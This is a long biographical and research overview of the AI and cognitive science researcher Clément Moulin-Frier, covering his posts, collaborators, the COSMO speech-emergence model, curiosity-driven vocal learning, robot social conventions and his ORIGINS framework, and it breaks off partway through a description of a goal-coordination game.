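# Clément Moulin-Frier: career and research, from the emergence of speech to the evolution of artificial populations

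## Career, posts and collaborators

Clément Moulin-Frier is a French researcher in artificial intelligence and cognitive science. He builds computer models in which speech, skills and shared habits arise among *agents*, meaning simulated or robotic individuals that perceive, act and usually learn. Since October 2019 he has held a permanent post at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, first in Bordeaux and since 2025 in Lyon.

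Moulin-Frier studies how humans came to keep inventing new problems and then learning to solve them. He calls this ability open-ended skill acquisition in *The Ecology of Open-Ended Skill Acquisition*, the thesis he defended in 2022. He objects there that cognitive science and AI mostly study it within one individual's life, although ecology, evolution and culture must have shaped it too. He framed the question this way some fifteen years after his first models, so it is partly a later reading of his own career. But he has been interested since the start in self-organisation, in which local interactions produce order in a whole system without an overall plan. His 2007 master's thesis was already about a society of interacting agents.

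### Grenoble, with a stay in Los Angeles

Moulin-Frier took two master's degrees in Grenoble, one in computer science at the Université Joseph Fourier in 2006 and one in cognitive science at the Grenoble Institute of Technology in 2007, according to his curriculum vitae (Moulin-Frier, 2020). His computer science thesis dealt with communicating objects and traceability, a subject he did not pursue. His cognitive science thesis dealt with deictic games, interactions in which one agent vocalises to draw another's attention to an object, and these games became the basis of his doctorate.

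Moulin-Frier worked on his PhD from September 2007 to June 2011 in the Speech and Cognition department of Gipsa-Lab, a laboratory in Grenoble. His supervisors were Jean-Luc Schwartz, a speech scientist; Pierre Bessière, who works in computer and cognitive science; and Julien Diard, who co-wrote nearly all the papers from the thesis with the other two. He studied how a communication system can emerge in a population of vocal agents that reason with probabilities. The model that grew out of this work, COSMO, was not published in full until 2015, in the target article of a special issue of the *Journal of Phonetics* that he also co-edited.

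From January to July 2009, midway through his doctorate, he was a visiting scholar at the University of Southern California on a scholarship from the Rhône-Alpes region. He and his host, Michael Arbib, a computational neuroscientist who studies the evolution of language, worked on how listeners recognise speech in an unfamiliar accent. They also examined what this implies for the motor theory of speech perception, which holds that we perceive speech through the movements that produce it. They published a paper on this work in 2013. Arbib also reviewed his PhD thesis, as did Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who employed Moulin-Frier soon afterwards.

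### Postdoctoral years and a company

In his first job after the doctorate, from September to December 2011, he worked on probabilistic models of decision making for the control of two-legged walking. Jacques Droulez supervised him in a laboratory for the physiology of perception and action at the Collège de France in Paris.

In January 2012 he joined Flowers, Oudeyer's group at Inria in Bordeaux, and stayed until November 2014. A short biography, BIYSC's *Clement Moulin*, has him there from 2011, but the month-by-month dates in the curriculum vitae are more likely right, since the Paris contract covered the last months of that year. Flowers is short for *Flowing Epigenetic Robots and Systems*, the title of the group's entry in AuréHAL, a French directory of laboratories. The team studies how sensorimotor, cognitive and social abilities develop in humans and machines. It builds robots that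 keep developing over their lifetime, and uses robots and computer models to help understand children.

Here he took up intrinsic motivation, the second idea that recurs in nearly all his later work. It is a drive to explore or practise for its own sake, which modellers represent as a reward that the agent generates internally. He applied it to a simulated infant learning to use its vocal tract. The first paper from this work, "Curiosity-driven phonetic learning", won a best paper award at the International Conference on Development and Learning in November 2012. He also started Explauto, an open-source software library for experiments on curiosity-driven learning, and was its main contributor until 2017. He programmed demonstrations for Poppy, an open-source humanoid robot, including for a three-day public hackathon in Paris in October 2014.

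From January 2015 to October 2017 he was a postdoctoral researcher under Paul Verschure at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Verschure's group, the laboratory of Synthetic, Perceptive, Emotive and Cognitive Systems (SPECS) (Moulin-Frier, 2020), combines computational neuroscience, psychology and robotics. Three European projects funded the post, and he worked on control architectures for robots and on how social behaviour emerges between agents. He also began teaching in a master's programme there and continued to teach a course until 2020.

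Moulin-Frier next worked as a research scientist at Cogitai, a company in Orange County, California, from October 2017 to July 2019. Cogitai was developing software that learns continually from its interaction with the world. Its executives, Peter Stone, Satinder Singh and Mark Ring, were academic specialists in *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error from rewards. The company later became part of Sony AI. None of the publications Moulin-Frier lists has Cogitai's name in its title or describes one of its products, so it is hard to say in detail what he did there, but reinforcement learning with several agents became his main method soon afterwards.

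### The permanent post and its grants

Inria appointed him as a permanent researcher in October 2019, and he returned to Flowers. In his 2020 curriculum vitae, he described his research plan, which was shaped by two grants, as running "from ecological constraints to the emergence of language".

ORIGINS (2020 to 2022), short for "Grounding AI in the Origins of Human Behavior", was an Inria "exploratory action" that funded a two-year postdoctoral position. Moulin-Frier still uses the name for the conceptual framework he set out in 2022.

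ECOCURL, the larger grant, came from the French National Research Agency, with Moulin-Frier as principal investigator. Inria's *Emergent communication through curiosity-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the project's own description, states two questions: under what conditions complex communication emerges in a population of artificial agents, and how such communication can then help the agents acquire an open-ended repertoire of cooperative skills. The project funded one PhD thesis, two research engineers (for twelve and six months) and four master's internships.

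ECOCURL ended up differing from its proposal. The team had planned a demonstration with few agents in a three-dimensional world like Minecraft, but instead built Vivarium, a two-dimensional simulator for very many agents. Large language models also became available in the meantime, providing the team with ready-made communicating agents. *Cultural evolution*, meaning change over time in what individuals pass on by social learning, had been the last of the project's three hypotheses and became a line of research in its own right. Several of the collaborations described below date from these changes.

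The team also took on smaller contracts to apply its methods outside the laboratory. In 2024, it signed an agreement with a partner called Pontos to apply its own models of evolving populations to fisheries management. Another project, with the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the company Thales, uses curiosity-driven search to find cases where a computer chip's cores interfere with one another.

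### The habilitation

In France, researchers need a qualification beyond the PhD, the *habilitation à diriger des recherches*, to supervise doctoral theses with full responsibility or apply for most professorships. The candidate writes a thesis that draws years of work into one programme and defends it before a jury. Researchers without the habilitation can normally only co-supervise students with someone who has it, which is why Moulin-Frier's 2020 curriculum vitae lists all his doctoral students as co-supervised.

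Moulin-Frier defended his thesis on 7 December 2022 at Inria's Bordeaux centre, according to Inria's announcement of the event, *The Ecology of Open-Ended Skill Acquisition* (2022). The subtitle describes a framework and experiments on "the interactions between environmental, adaptive, multi-agent and cultural dynamics". The reviewers were Jean-Baptiste Mouret of Inria, Yukie Nagai of the University of Tokyo and Dan Dediu of the University of Barcelona. The examiners were David Ha, then head of strategy at the company Stability AI, Nicolas Bredeche of Sorbonne Université and Emmanuel Dupoux of the École normale supérieure and the EHESS in Paris. Oudeyer sat on the jury as mentor. The jury included people from robotics, linguistics, artificial evolution and the study of infant language, and the thesis makes claims in all of these fields. Nagai and Bredeche spoke at a workshop the same afternoon,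 as did Martí Sánchez-Fibla from Barcelona.

### The move to Lyon

Inria reports that he moved in 2025 to BioTiC, a team at its Lyon centre, to extend his simulations of evolving populations to computational biology. He still works with Flowers on cellular automata (grids whose cells change according to local rules) and on comparing biological and cultural evolution.

One official record seems to conflict with this. RNSR's *BIOTIC Biologie Théorique et Computationnelle* (2025), the team's entry in the French national register of research structures, lists the team as created in 2025 but, in an update of 4 August 2025, marks it as closed. The entry gives no closing date or reason. The team may have been dissolved within months, but the change could equally be administrative, for instance if the register had moved the team under another number.

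*The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, August 2026), which Moulin-Frier co-authored, gives his address as Inria, the engineering school INSA Lyon and the laboratory CITI, in Villeurbanne, next to Lyon. These affiliations match the register's entry for BioTiC, which lists Inria and INSA Lyon as the team's two parent institutions and CITI as one of the laboratories to which it is attached. He was therefore certainly at Inria in Lyon in the summer of 2026, but the paper does not mention BioTiC, so it does not confirm that the team still exists under that name.

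BioTiC's name translates as "theoretical and computational biology". The register lists Guillaume Beslon, who earlier led another Lyon team, as its contact person. LIRIS's *Équipe Beagle* describes that earlier team, now inactive, as working on computational biology and artificial evolution. Its members built artificial organisms in software and studied them to understand natural ones. BioTiC seems likely to continue in this direction, though no source states this outright. If so, Moulin-Frier's colleagues have changed more than his methods.

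### Doctoral students

The first doctoral student he helped to supervise was Sébastien Forestier, who came to Flowers for a master's project in 2014 and stayed for a PhD. The subject on record, active learning strategies in models of infant vocal development, continued Moulin-Frier's own work of those years. In Barcelona he co-supervised Jordi-Ysard Puigbò, who studied how the value of a stimulus modulates visual processing in the cortex and how a robot controller could use the same principle.

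After returning to Bordeaux, he worked with the doctoral students Tristan Karch and Mayalen Etcheverry, who both defended their theses in 2023. Karch studied agents that learn language by relating it to what they see and do, and populations of agents that invent a shared language of drawings. Etcheverry developed curiosity-driven algorithms for scientific discovery. They search a simulated system for as many different self-organised patterns as possible, rather than for a single best one as an ordinary optimiser would. Gautier Hamon, whose thesis was funded by ECOCURL, defended in 2025. He simulated large populations that reproduce, die and alter their surroundings in simulations that are never reset, and devoted one chapter to the emergence of agriculture among learning agents.

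Inria lists four more theses as still in progress:

- Jérémy Perez studies cultural evolution, partly in populations of language models, and has also taken part in a study of how people choose their own goals among BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers.
- Marko Cvjetko, who is based in Bordeaux, trains agents to set themselves goals inside a cellular automaton and to reach them with small interventions. He is the first author of the paper of August 2026.
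- Bastien Morel works on tools that let a human guide such a search while it runs.
- Timothé Boulet is the fourth. Inria ties his thesis to the project's lines of research in general terms only, without naming a subject.

Master's students contributed more to the publications than is usual. Jules Brochard's project at Flowers became a journal article on why the jaw dominates early babbling. Ismael Freire's project in Barcelona, on how social conventions form, was followed by a *PLOS ONE* article with Freire as first author.

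### Co-authors

Oudeyer is the constant. He has been referee, employer, mentor and co-author, and their joint papers run from 2012 to 2026.

Moulin-Frier has worked with researchers in Barcelona for almost as long. Martí Sánchez-Fibla was his colleague at SPECS, and in 2015 the two published a model of agents that learn to take turns. They then shared a Spanish research grant, INSOCO (2017 to 2020), on social interaction between agents. They later worked with Ricard Solé, a specialist in complex systems at the same university, on a 2024 article about groups of agents that learn to keep forest fires small. Hamon visited Barcelona for research that year on a mobility grant. Since 2025, students in a master's course that Moulin-Frier used to teach at the university have done their practical work on Vivarium.

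Eleni Nisioti did more than any other co-author to help Moulin-Frier build the ecological side of the programme. She worked on ECOCURL for six months as a research engineer, but their joint work extends well beyond that post. It includes a 2021 preprint with the same title as the ORIGINS grant, models of how changing environments affect a population's capacity to adapt, and experiments on how the shape of a social network affects what a group can invent. Ida Momennejad of Microsoft Research in New York joined them for the network experiments.

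Maxime Derex, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse, studies cultural evolution in humans and co-directs Perez's thesis. Nobody at Flowers had that background, and the experiments on language models take their questions and designs from his field. Bert Chan, then at Google Brain in Tokyo, is the inventor of Lenia, the continuous cellular automaton on which Hamon, Etcheverry and Cvjetko have all worked, and he co-authored several of the resulting papers. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University near Boston, began working with the group through the same line of research. The group has worked with him to apply its search algorithms to models of gene regulatory networks, the closest Moulin-Frier's published work had come to biology proper before he moved to Lyon.

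## How speech could begin: the Grenoble model and the babbling learner

The human vocal tract can produce hundreds of different vowels, but most languages use only three to six of them and very few use more than twelve, according to *From holistic to discrete speech sounds*, a chapter in Maggie Tallerman's *Language Origins*. Some vowels are also far more common across languages than others. Moulin-Frier's doctoral work was about where such regularities come from.

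Phoneticians already had two good answers. Björn Lindblom's *dispersion theory* holds that languages keep their sounds far apart so that listeners do not confuse them. Kenneth Stevens's *quantal theory* starts from the observation that in some positions a large movement of the tongue barely changes the sound, while in others a tiny one changes it a lot. It holds that languages place their sounds in the stable regions and use the unstable ones as boundaries.

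Both theories start from people who already talk to each other. In *Emergence du langage par jeux déictiques dans une société d’agents sensori-moteurs* (2008), Moulin-Frier, Schwartz and colleagues tried to derive both principles from *deixis*, or pointing things out to others, an older behaviour that other primates also show. They took the idea from the "Vocalize to Localize" theory, according to which speech began as a way of pointing with the voice.

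### COSMO: one agent, five variables

Moulin-Frier developed the model in his thesis, *The role of perception-action relations in spoken communication* (2011), and Moulin-Frier, Diard and colleagues (2015), in *COSMO (“Communicating about Objects using Sensory-Motor Operations”)*, presented it in full. A COSMO agent can both speak and listen, and it has an internal copy of the whole exchange between a speaker and a listener. The copy has five variables:

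- C, whether communication succeeds (1 if speaker and listener have the same object in mind, 0 if not)
- O_S, the object the speaker means
- S, the sound
- M, the motor gesture, meaning the movement of the vocal tract that makes the sound
- O_L, the object the listener understands

In this order the letters spell the model's name. An "object" can be a thing in the world, but in the studies of perception it is any unit that both sides know, such as a syllable or a vowel. The agent's knowledge is a joint probability over all five variables, which the authors break into five factors:

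P(C O_S S M O_L) = P(O_S) P(M | O_S) P(S | M) P(O_L | S) P(C | O_S O_L)

The first factor is how often each object comes up, which is the same for all objects. The second gives the gestures the agent uses for an object, the third gives the sound that a gesture produces, and the fourth gives the object that a sound suggests. The fifth only checks whether this object matches the original one. To speak or to understand, the agent computes a conditional probability from the product of these factors, which the authors call putting a question to the model.

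This gave them a way into an old dispute. Auditory theories hold, against motor theories, that we recognise sounds directly, without recovering the speaker's movements. Perceptuo-motor theories, which Schwartz defends, combine the two. Moulin-Frier, Laurent and colleagues (2012), in *Adverse conditions improve distinguishability of auditory, motor and perceptuo-motor theories of speech*, wrote all three as questions about the same sound S:

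- Auditory: P(O_L | S). The agent looks up which object the sound suggests and uses no knowledge of movement.
- Motor: P(O_S | S), which is proportional to the sum of P(M | O_S) P(S | M) over all gestures M. The agent works back from the sound to the gestures that could have made it, and from those to the object.
- Perceptuo-motor: P(O_S | S, C = 1). The agent assumes that both routes must lead to the same object, and the answer is the product of the other two, rescaled to add up to one.

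### Telling the theories apart

The first result of the 2012 study was a proof that the auditory and motor questions can have exactly the same answer. In the model, a "master" agent produces sounds for objects, and the learner acquires its auditory knowledge by noting which sound goes with which object. Because the master's gestures produce those sounds, this knowledge already reflects how the master moves. If the learner also knows exactly how gestures turn into sounds, and would use the same gestures as the master, then inferring the object from the sound by way of the gestures gives the same probabilities as recognizing it directly. No listening test could then separate the two theories. Auditory theorists had made a similar argument in words.

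The two theories can be distinguished only when one of these assumptions fails, so Moulin-Frier and his colleagues violated each one in turn. They began with two objects and represented each gesture and sound as a single number between −10 and 10.

When they added noise to the sounds, the outcome depended on the relation between gesture and sound. If the relation was close to a straight line, the motor model always did better than the auditory one. If it had a steep jump in the middle, as in Stevens's theory, the auditory model did better at low noise, because the sounds already fell into two clusters, but the motor model overtook it as the noise grew.

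Next they gave the learner different gestures from the master's, as if the two had different accents. This didn't affect the auditory model, because the incoming sounds were the same. Oddly for a theory of how we understand other people, the motor model did best when the learner's own two gestures were as far apart as possible, not when they matched the master's.

The noise results also held for vowels from a realistic vocal-tract model. Rounding the lips turns [i] into [y] (the vowel of French *tu*) with an abrupt change in sound, and here the auditory model performed better over a wide range of noise levels. Moving the jaw and tongue from [y] to [a] changes the sound smoothly, and here the auditory model always performed worse. This predicts that, in noise, disturbing a listener's lips during an [i]–[y] test should impair perception less than disturbing the tongue or jaw during a [y]–[a]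 test. Moulin-Frier and colleagues also point to existing experiments in which interfering with the motor system affected speech perception only when the speech was noisy. Those findings fit the model but do not test this more specific prediction.

The perceptuo-motor model scored at least as well as the others in every condition. I would give this little weight, because the scoring favours that model. Even in perfect conditions it multiplies two identical sets of probabilities, which raises an 80% probability for the right object to 94% but would not help an agent that simply chose the most likely object. The difference between the two routes seems better supported. A later thesis on COSMO, *Bayesian modeling of the joint development of perception, action and phonology*, followed how each kind of knowledge develops and also found that auditory knowledge suits ordinary speech, while motor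 knowledge generalises better to difficult conditions.

### Deictic games

So far the agents have learned from a master who already has a code. In a deictic game nobody does. Moulin-Frier and colleagues let a small population play as follows:

1. Two agents meet at random in front of an object. One is the speaker and the other the listener.
2. The speaker chooses a gesture, which produces a sound.
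3. The listener hears the sound and knows which object it belongs to, because the agents can also point and share attention.
4. The speaker updates its record of the gestures it uses for that object, and the listener its record of the sounds it has heard for it.

The outcome depends on how the speaker chooses a sound in step 2. In an illustration with invented numbers, there are two objects, a fruit and a stone, and three possible sounds, and the speaker wants to point out the fruit. It formed a habit in the earlier games where it spoke, and in those where it listened, it learned how likely each sound is to mean the fruit.

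| Sound | Speaker's habit for the fruit | Probability that it means the fruit | Product | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 46% |
| High | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 50% |

A "reflex" speaker follows its habit and mostly makes the middle sound, which leaves the listener unsure what it means. A "communicative" speaker makes the high sound, which is the most likely to be understood. A "hybrid" speaker draws from the last column, so it now slightly prefers the high sound to the middle one. If it makes the high sound, both agents will associate that sound more strongly with the fruit in later games. These three speakers correspond to the motor, auditory and perceptuo-motor questions, applied to speaking.

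Each version ran with four agents and four objects for 100,000 games. Reflex speakers were understood about 25% of the time, which is chance with four objects. Communicative speakers reached about 80% and hybrid speakers 100%. The agents also followed two principles that nobody had programmed into them. The successful populations spread their gestures out, as dispersion theory predicts. When the relation between gesture and sound had a sharp jump and there were only two objects, the agents placed one gesture on each side of the jump, as quantal theory predicts.

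### From points on a line to vowels and syllables

The sounds in these games were points on a line. For real vowels, each gesture is a setting of a simulated vocal tract, with seven parameters for articulators such as the jaw, tongue and lips, and each sound is a set of *formants*, the resonant frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another. In early runs, the agents' vowels spread out within the vowel triangle, the space with [i], [a] and [u] at its corners, in line with Lindblom's classic results. The plan for getting from vowels to syllables was to add the up-and-down jaw cycle of chewing, which is the origin of the syllable according to another theory.

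In their 2015 article, Moulin-Frier and colleagues report that COSMO predicts the main regularities of vowels, stop consonants (sounds such as [b], [d] and [g]) and syllables in human languages. The result concerns common patterns and does not explain the peculiarities of any one language. It also depends on how much they build into the model. In 2008 they had argued for putting as much knowledge as possible about the vocal tract and the ear into such simulations, and contrasted this with work, such as Oudeyer's, that starts from as few assumptions as possible.

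### Sound systems without communication

In *Phonemic coding might be a result of sensory-motor coupling dynamics*, Oudeyer had described a population of agents that develops a shared sound system with no need to communicate. Each agent has two connected neural maps, one for hearing and one for moving the vocal tract. Random activity in the maps makes the agent babble. The agent learns which sounds its movements produce, and its neighbours hear those sounds too. Neurons that are rarely active die off. The agents in a group settle on the same few sounds and combine them systematically, and their vowel inventories resemble human ones. Even an agent on its own develops reusable building blocks.

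In the deictic games, speakers who ignored the listener never arrived at a common code. Such a reflex speaker learns its gestures only from its own past gestures, so nothing it hears can change what it says. In Oudeyer's model, hearing and speaking are linked from the start, so agents can come to share sounds without wishing to be understood. A shared code therefore needs some link between hearing and speaking, and a wish to be understood is only one way to provide it. The sounds that Oudeyer's agents share do not stand for anything.

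Oudeyer returned to the subject in a commentary on the COSMO article, *Open challenges in understanding development and evolution of speech forms* (2015). He objects that COSMO assumes much of what a theory of the origin of speech should explain. Its agents can already switch between speaking and listening and agree on what they are referring to, and they are programmed to try to communicate. The model explains how a population with these abilities settles on a code, but not how the abilities arose. Oudeyer does not call this a weakness in itself, because the model's assumptions are stated openly. I think that is fair, but the assumptions limit COSMO to explaining the forms of speech, not its origin.

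Carol Fowler made a different objection in the title of her commentary: COSMO's "motor theory" is not the one Liberman, Cooper and Mattingly proposed. If she is right, the 2012 comparison has less bearing on the best-known motor theory than it seems to. dblp's contents list for *Journal of Phonetics, Volume 53* (2015) shows no reply from the COSMO team to either objection.

### A learner that babbles out of curiosity

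Oudeyer's commentary points to one way of starting earlier, which is to model an infant who does not yet know what speech is for. He had already built such a model with Moulin-Frier and Sao Mai Nguyen. Infants squeal and growl for about three months and then make vowel-like sounds. Syllables appear at around seven months, and the surrounding language begins to shape their sounds only at around ten. Earlier computer models had these phases programmed in, with a fixed switch from babbling to imitation. In *Self-Organization of Early Vocal Development in Infants and Machines*, Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013) asked whether the phases could arise by themselves in a learner that practises whatever it is getting better at.

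The learner controls a simulated vocal tract. Each vocalisation lasts 800 milliseconds and consists of two successive commands to nine controls, seven for the shape of the tract and two for air pressure and voicing. The learner hears the result as six numbers, the loudness and the first two formants in an earlier and a later time window. It does not know how the 18 command values produce the six numbers and has to find out by trying. Each trial goes like this:

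1. The learner picks a sound as its goal, s_g.
2. It uses what it has learned so far to choose a gesture that might produce that sound.
3. It makes the gesture and hears the actual sound, s.
4. It scores its competence, c, and updates both its knowledge of the vocal tract and its record of where it is improving.

The score is

c = e^(−‖s_g − s‖)

where ‖s_g − s‖ is the distance between the intended and the actual sound. A perfect hit scores 1, a miss by a distance of 1 scores about 0.37, and a miss by 2 about 0.14.

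The learner chooses goals by *learning progress*, the rise in its score over recent attempts, rather than by the score itself. It divides its recent goals into regions and measures whether its score in each has risen over time (technically, the covariance of score and time). It then draws most new goals from the regions with the steepest rise, so it rarely practises sounds that it always gets right or always gets wrong.

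The authors first let the learner practise alone, in nine runs of 240,000 vocalisations each. In the clearest run, it spent roughly the first 30,000 mostly silent or making sound in only one of the two time windows ("unarticulated" sounds). From then until about 150,000, about 89% of its vocalisations were unarticulated. After that, about 82% were "articulated", with sound in both windows. Most of the other runs began the same way but were less clear-cut. Articulated sounds became dominant in the third stage in only four of the nine runs and in the second stage in two, and three runs ended with mostly unarticulated sounds. The authors acknowledge that they drew the boundaries between stages by eye.

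They compare the last stage to babbling with syllables, which seems generous to me. In the clearest run, only 6.5% of the vocalisations in that stage had the consonant-vowel form of *ba*, and 67.5% were one vowel-like sound followed by another. Some of the "consonants" were only changes in voicing.

The order of the stages also depends partly on the set-up. The vocal tract is silent in its resting position, and silence always sounds the same, so it is the easiest goal to master. Unarticulated sounds vary in up to three of the six numbers, and articulated ones in all six. Moulin-Frier and colleagues accept that clear stages probably require some sounds to be harder than others. All nine runs used learning progress to choose goals, so without a comparison with random goals it is hard to say how much of the order comes from curiosity and how much from differences in difficulty.

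In a second experiment the learner could also hear an adult, whose "language" consisted of two sounds. Before each attempt it chose between a goal of its own and one of the adult's sounds, again favouring whichever had recently brought more progress. At first imitation brought none, because the learner could not yet produce the adult's sounds, and it mostly practised alone. After about 450 updates of its knowledge of the vocal tract, imitation began to bring progress and the learner used both strategies about equally. It then imitated more and more, until it had mastered the adult's sounds and lost interest. With three different adults, the early vocalisations were much alike, but the later ones differed according to what the learner had heard. I find this the more convincing of the two experiments, because the rule that chose the learner's own goals also produced the switch to imitation.

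The learner's situation is still very different from a real infant's. The simulated adult never responds to the learner, and its sounds are ones that the learner's own vocal tract can copy exactly. A baby's vocal tract is much smaller than an adult's and shaped differently, so a baby has to work out which of its own sounds count as the same as its mother's. In the special issue, Messum and Howard (2015) took up this problem with a simulated infant called Elija, which learns the correspondences from how human caregivers respond to it. The 2013 model can be tested with real babies. If it is right, infants who hear simple sounds such as growls should start to be influenced by them earlier than infants who hear only ordinary speech.

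Neither model explains how a learner that has found speech sounds through play could discover that they also influence other people. The curious learner ends up with no use for its sounds, while COSMO's agents are built to use sounds to communicate from the start. Oudeyer lists this missing step as an open problem.

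## Robots and groups of learning agents: Barcelona and the return to Bordeaux

The simulated infant of 2013 practised alone or next to an adult who never responded to it. In Barcelona, from 2015, Moulin-Frier worked on agents whose partners react to them, such as a person across a table or another robot heading for the same reward. Back in Bordeaux, he combined the two lines of work to study what happens when several curious agents share an environment.

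### Distributed Adaptive Control and the iCub

Paul Verschure's theory of the mind and brain, Distributed Adaptive Control (DAC), describes an agent as four layers of control that all run at once:

- The *somatic* layer is the body, with its sensors, motors and needs.
- The *reactive* layer consists of built-in behaviours that keep each need within a normal range, much as an animal looks for food when its blood sugar drops.
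- The *adaptive* layer learns from the experience that these behaviours produce.
- The *contextual* layer keeps memories over longer periods and uses them for goals and plans.

An agent with built-in behaviours acts before it has learned anything, so the adaptive layer has something to learn from. Plans can later override the reflexes.

In *DAC-h3*, Moulin-Frier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) applied the theory to the iCub, a humanoid robot 104 cm tall. The robot has a drive to acquire knowledge and a drive to express it, instead of a need for food. The level of each drive falls over time. The first falls faster the more the robot has left to learn about the people, objects and body parts in front of it, and the second falls faster the more it knows. When a level reaches a threshold, the robot acts and the level resets. In a new scene, the robot therefore mostly asks questions. As it learns,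 it shifts to telling people what it knows, and a new object or visitor makes it ask questions again.

To learn the name of an object, the iCub points at it, looks at it and asks a person what it is called. To learn about one of its own fingers, it moves the finger and asks for its name, then asks the person to touch it, so that it can connect the word with the joint and the patch of skin. Asking also avoids a problem described by the philosopher W. V. Quine, that a learner who hears a new word has to guess what the speaker is referring to. When the robot points first, the person, who already knows the words, has to work out what the robot is referring to.

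The robot could also use what it had learned. When it was told to take a cube that was out of reach, it asked the person to push the cube to the middle of the table and then pulled it in. It could name actions it had just seen, such as a push or a wave. It could recount an earlier encounter and give reasons for what happened, for instance that it had asked for a toy because it had failed to grasp it.

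Before the robot met anyone, the engineers had written its action plans, which Moulin-Frier and colleagues call quite rigid, and the sentence patterns for its questions. Its memory already had slots for a name or a touch, so its curiosity consisted of filling them. The babbling learner had a harder task because it had to estimate where it was improving.

### How two robots settle on a convention

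Driving on the right is a convention because it works as long as everyone expects it, and driving on the left would have worked as well. *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2020) uses two of the DAC layers to model how such conventions form. The model is applied to a game called the "Battle of the Exes", in which two people who have just separated take their coffee break at the same time and have only two cafés to choose from, one better than the other. If they meet, neither enjoys the break. They can avoid meeting by taking turns at the better café or by always leaving it to the same person.

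Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, had already run the game with people. In the "ballistic" condition, players chose at the start of a round and could not change course, while in the "dynamic" condition they could steer throughout. The experimenters also varied the stakes, the gap between the two rewards. Players who could steer earned more and shared it more evenly, and high stakes led to more stable patterns among them.

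Freire and colleagues replaced the people with simulated two-wheeled robots. The better reward was worth 2 points at low stakes and 4 at high stakes, and the other was always worth 1. A robot's reactive layer steers it towards rewards and away from the other robot. Before each round, its adaptive layer chooses to go for the better reward, to go for the lesser one, or to leave the round to the reflexes. If it picks a reward, it switches off the attraction to the other one. It bases this choice only on how the last round ended for it (better reward, lesser reward or tie), and it learns from the error

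e = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward from the round, s and s′ are the previous and new outcomes, and V is the future reward the robot expects after an outcome. The factor γ, set to 0.4 in this model, makes later rewards count for less. If e is positive, the round went better than expected, and the robot becomes more likely to make the same choice in the same situation.

Fifty pairs of robots played each version for 50 or 60 rounds. In the table, efficiency is the share of the available reward that a pair collected. Surprise measures how hard it is to predict a round from the earlier ones, so a firm convention gives a low value.

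| Condition | Efficiency, people | Efficiency, robots | Surprise, people | Surprise, robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, low stakes | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Ballistic, high stakes | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| Dynamic, low stakes | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.17 |
| Dynamic, high stakes | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 1.09 |

Robots that could steer were as efficient as people and almost exactly as fair, but the match is less impressive because Freire and colleagues chose the learning parameters to fit the human data. Their tests with one layer removed are more informative. Efficiency fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.5 with only the reflexes and about 0.45 with only the learning. Two players who each tossed a coin would collide in half of the rounds and score 0.5, so neither layer alone did better than chance. The combination probably works because the reflex turns many rounds in which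 both robots have chosen the same reward into successes, which the learning layer can then build on.

The model does less well at forming conventions. The robots' outcomes were nearly twice as surprising as people's, although high stakes made them more stable, as in the human experiment. Some pairs settled into taking turns, or into one robot always getting the better reward. Freire and colleagues attribute the gap to the simple learning method, because a person can grasp taking turns as one idea, while the robot has to learn separately what to do after each outcome. The robot also has no model of its partner, unlike a COSMO agent, which has an internal model of the whole exchange between speaker and listener.

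As Freire and colleagues raised the better reward from 1 to 32 times the lesser one, the robots relied on their reflexes in fewer rounds. The model therefore predicts that people will form conventions faster as the gap between the rewards widens, a prediction that experimenters could test.

### The argument of the habilitation

Freire and colleagues assume that evolution supplied the robots' reflexes. In his 2022 thesis, Moulin-Frier made this kind of assumption a subject of research. Cognitive science and AI usually model a single lifetime, and such models start with abilities that themselves need explaining. He looks for the explanation in ecology, evolution and culture, which interacted over much longer periods.

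*Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* and its successor, *Grounding an Ecological Theory of Artificial Intelligence in Human Evolution*, both from 2021, take their hypotheses from human behavioural ecology. This field explains human behaviour as adaptations to major changes in our ecological niche. Both papers emphasise the complexity of the environment, which reinforcement-learning researchers had rarely treated as a cause of intelligence.

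The thesis gives the resulting framework, ORIGINS, three levels, which Inria describes as follows:

1. Complex environments, and the way members of a population affect one another, drive the evolution of *autotelic* agents. These are agents that set their own goals and learn to reach them (from the Greek for "self" and "end").
2. Autotelic agents explore, and they also have reasons to cooperate and compete. Out of this comes a cultural repertoire, a growing stock of techniques, signals and forms of social organisation that they pass on by social learning.
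3. Once the repertoire is rich enough, it acts back on its own causes. It makes the environment more complex, the agents more capable and their interactions more involved. The agents then face new problems, and the process has no natural end.

Moulin-Frier assigns his own earlier models, the babbling infant and COSMO, to the second of these levels, as ways a repertoire could start. Each experiment has to take a lot for granted, and the infant's designers built in the curiosity that the first level should explain. Nobody has yet run a simulation that goes from the first level to the third, and Inria calls this a long-term objective. For now ORIGINS is mainly a way of ordering hypotheses, and researchers can test its steps only one at a time.

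### Agents that choose their own goals

The ECOCURL project tested some of the later steps. It started from three hypotheses:

- Intrinsic motivation encourages communication to emerge among agents that need to cooperate.
- The environment and the agents' cognitive make-up shape the structure of that communication, especially whether it is *compositional*, meaning that agents build messages from reusable parts.
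- Compositional communication lets agents acquire ever more complex cooperative skills, which could lead to open-ended cultural evolution.

The first hypothesis raises a problem. If each agent picks its own goals, two agents will seldom pick the same one, and some goals require two agents. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, using two agents in a room with six landmarks. Of the 21 possible goals, six require someone to reach one particular landmark, which an agent can do alone. The other 15 each involve two landmarks, so the agents have to split up. An agent gets a reward only for its own goal and cannot see the other's. Agents that draw their goals independently and at random agree in only about one episode in 21.

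The solution, the *goal-coordination game*, adds a short exchange before each episode. Each agent has a table with a row for every goal and a column for each of 30 messages, which mean nothing at first. Each cell holds the reward that the agent expects when it combines that message with that goal. The game goes like this:

1. Chance makes one agent the leader and the other the follower.
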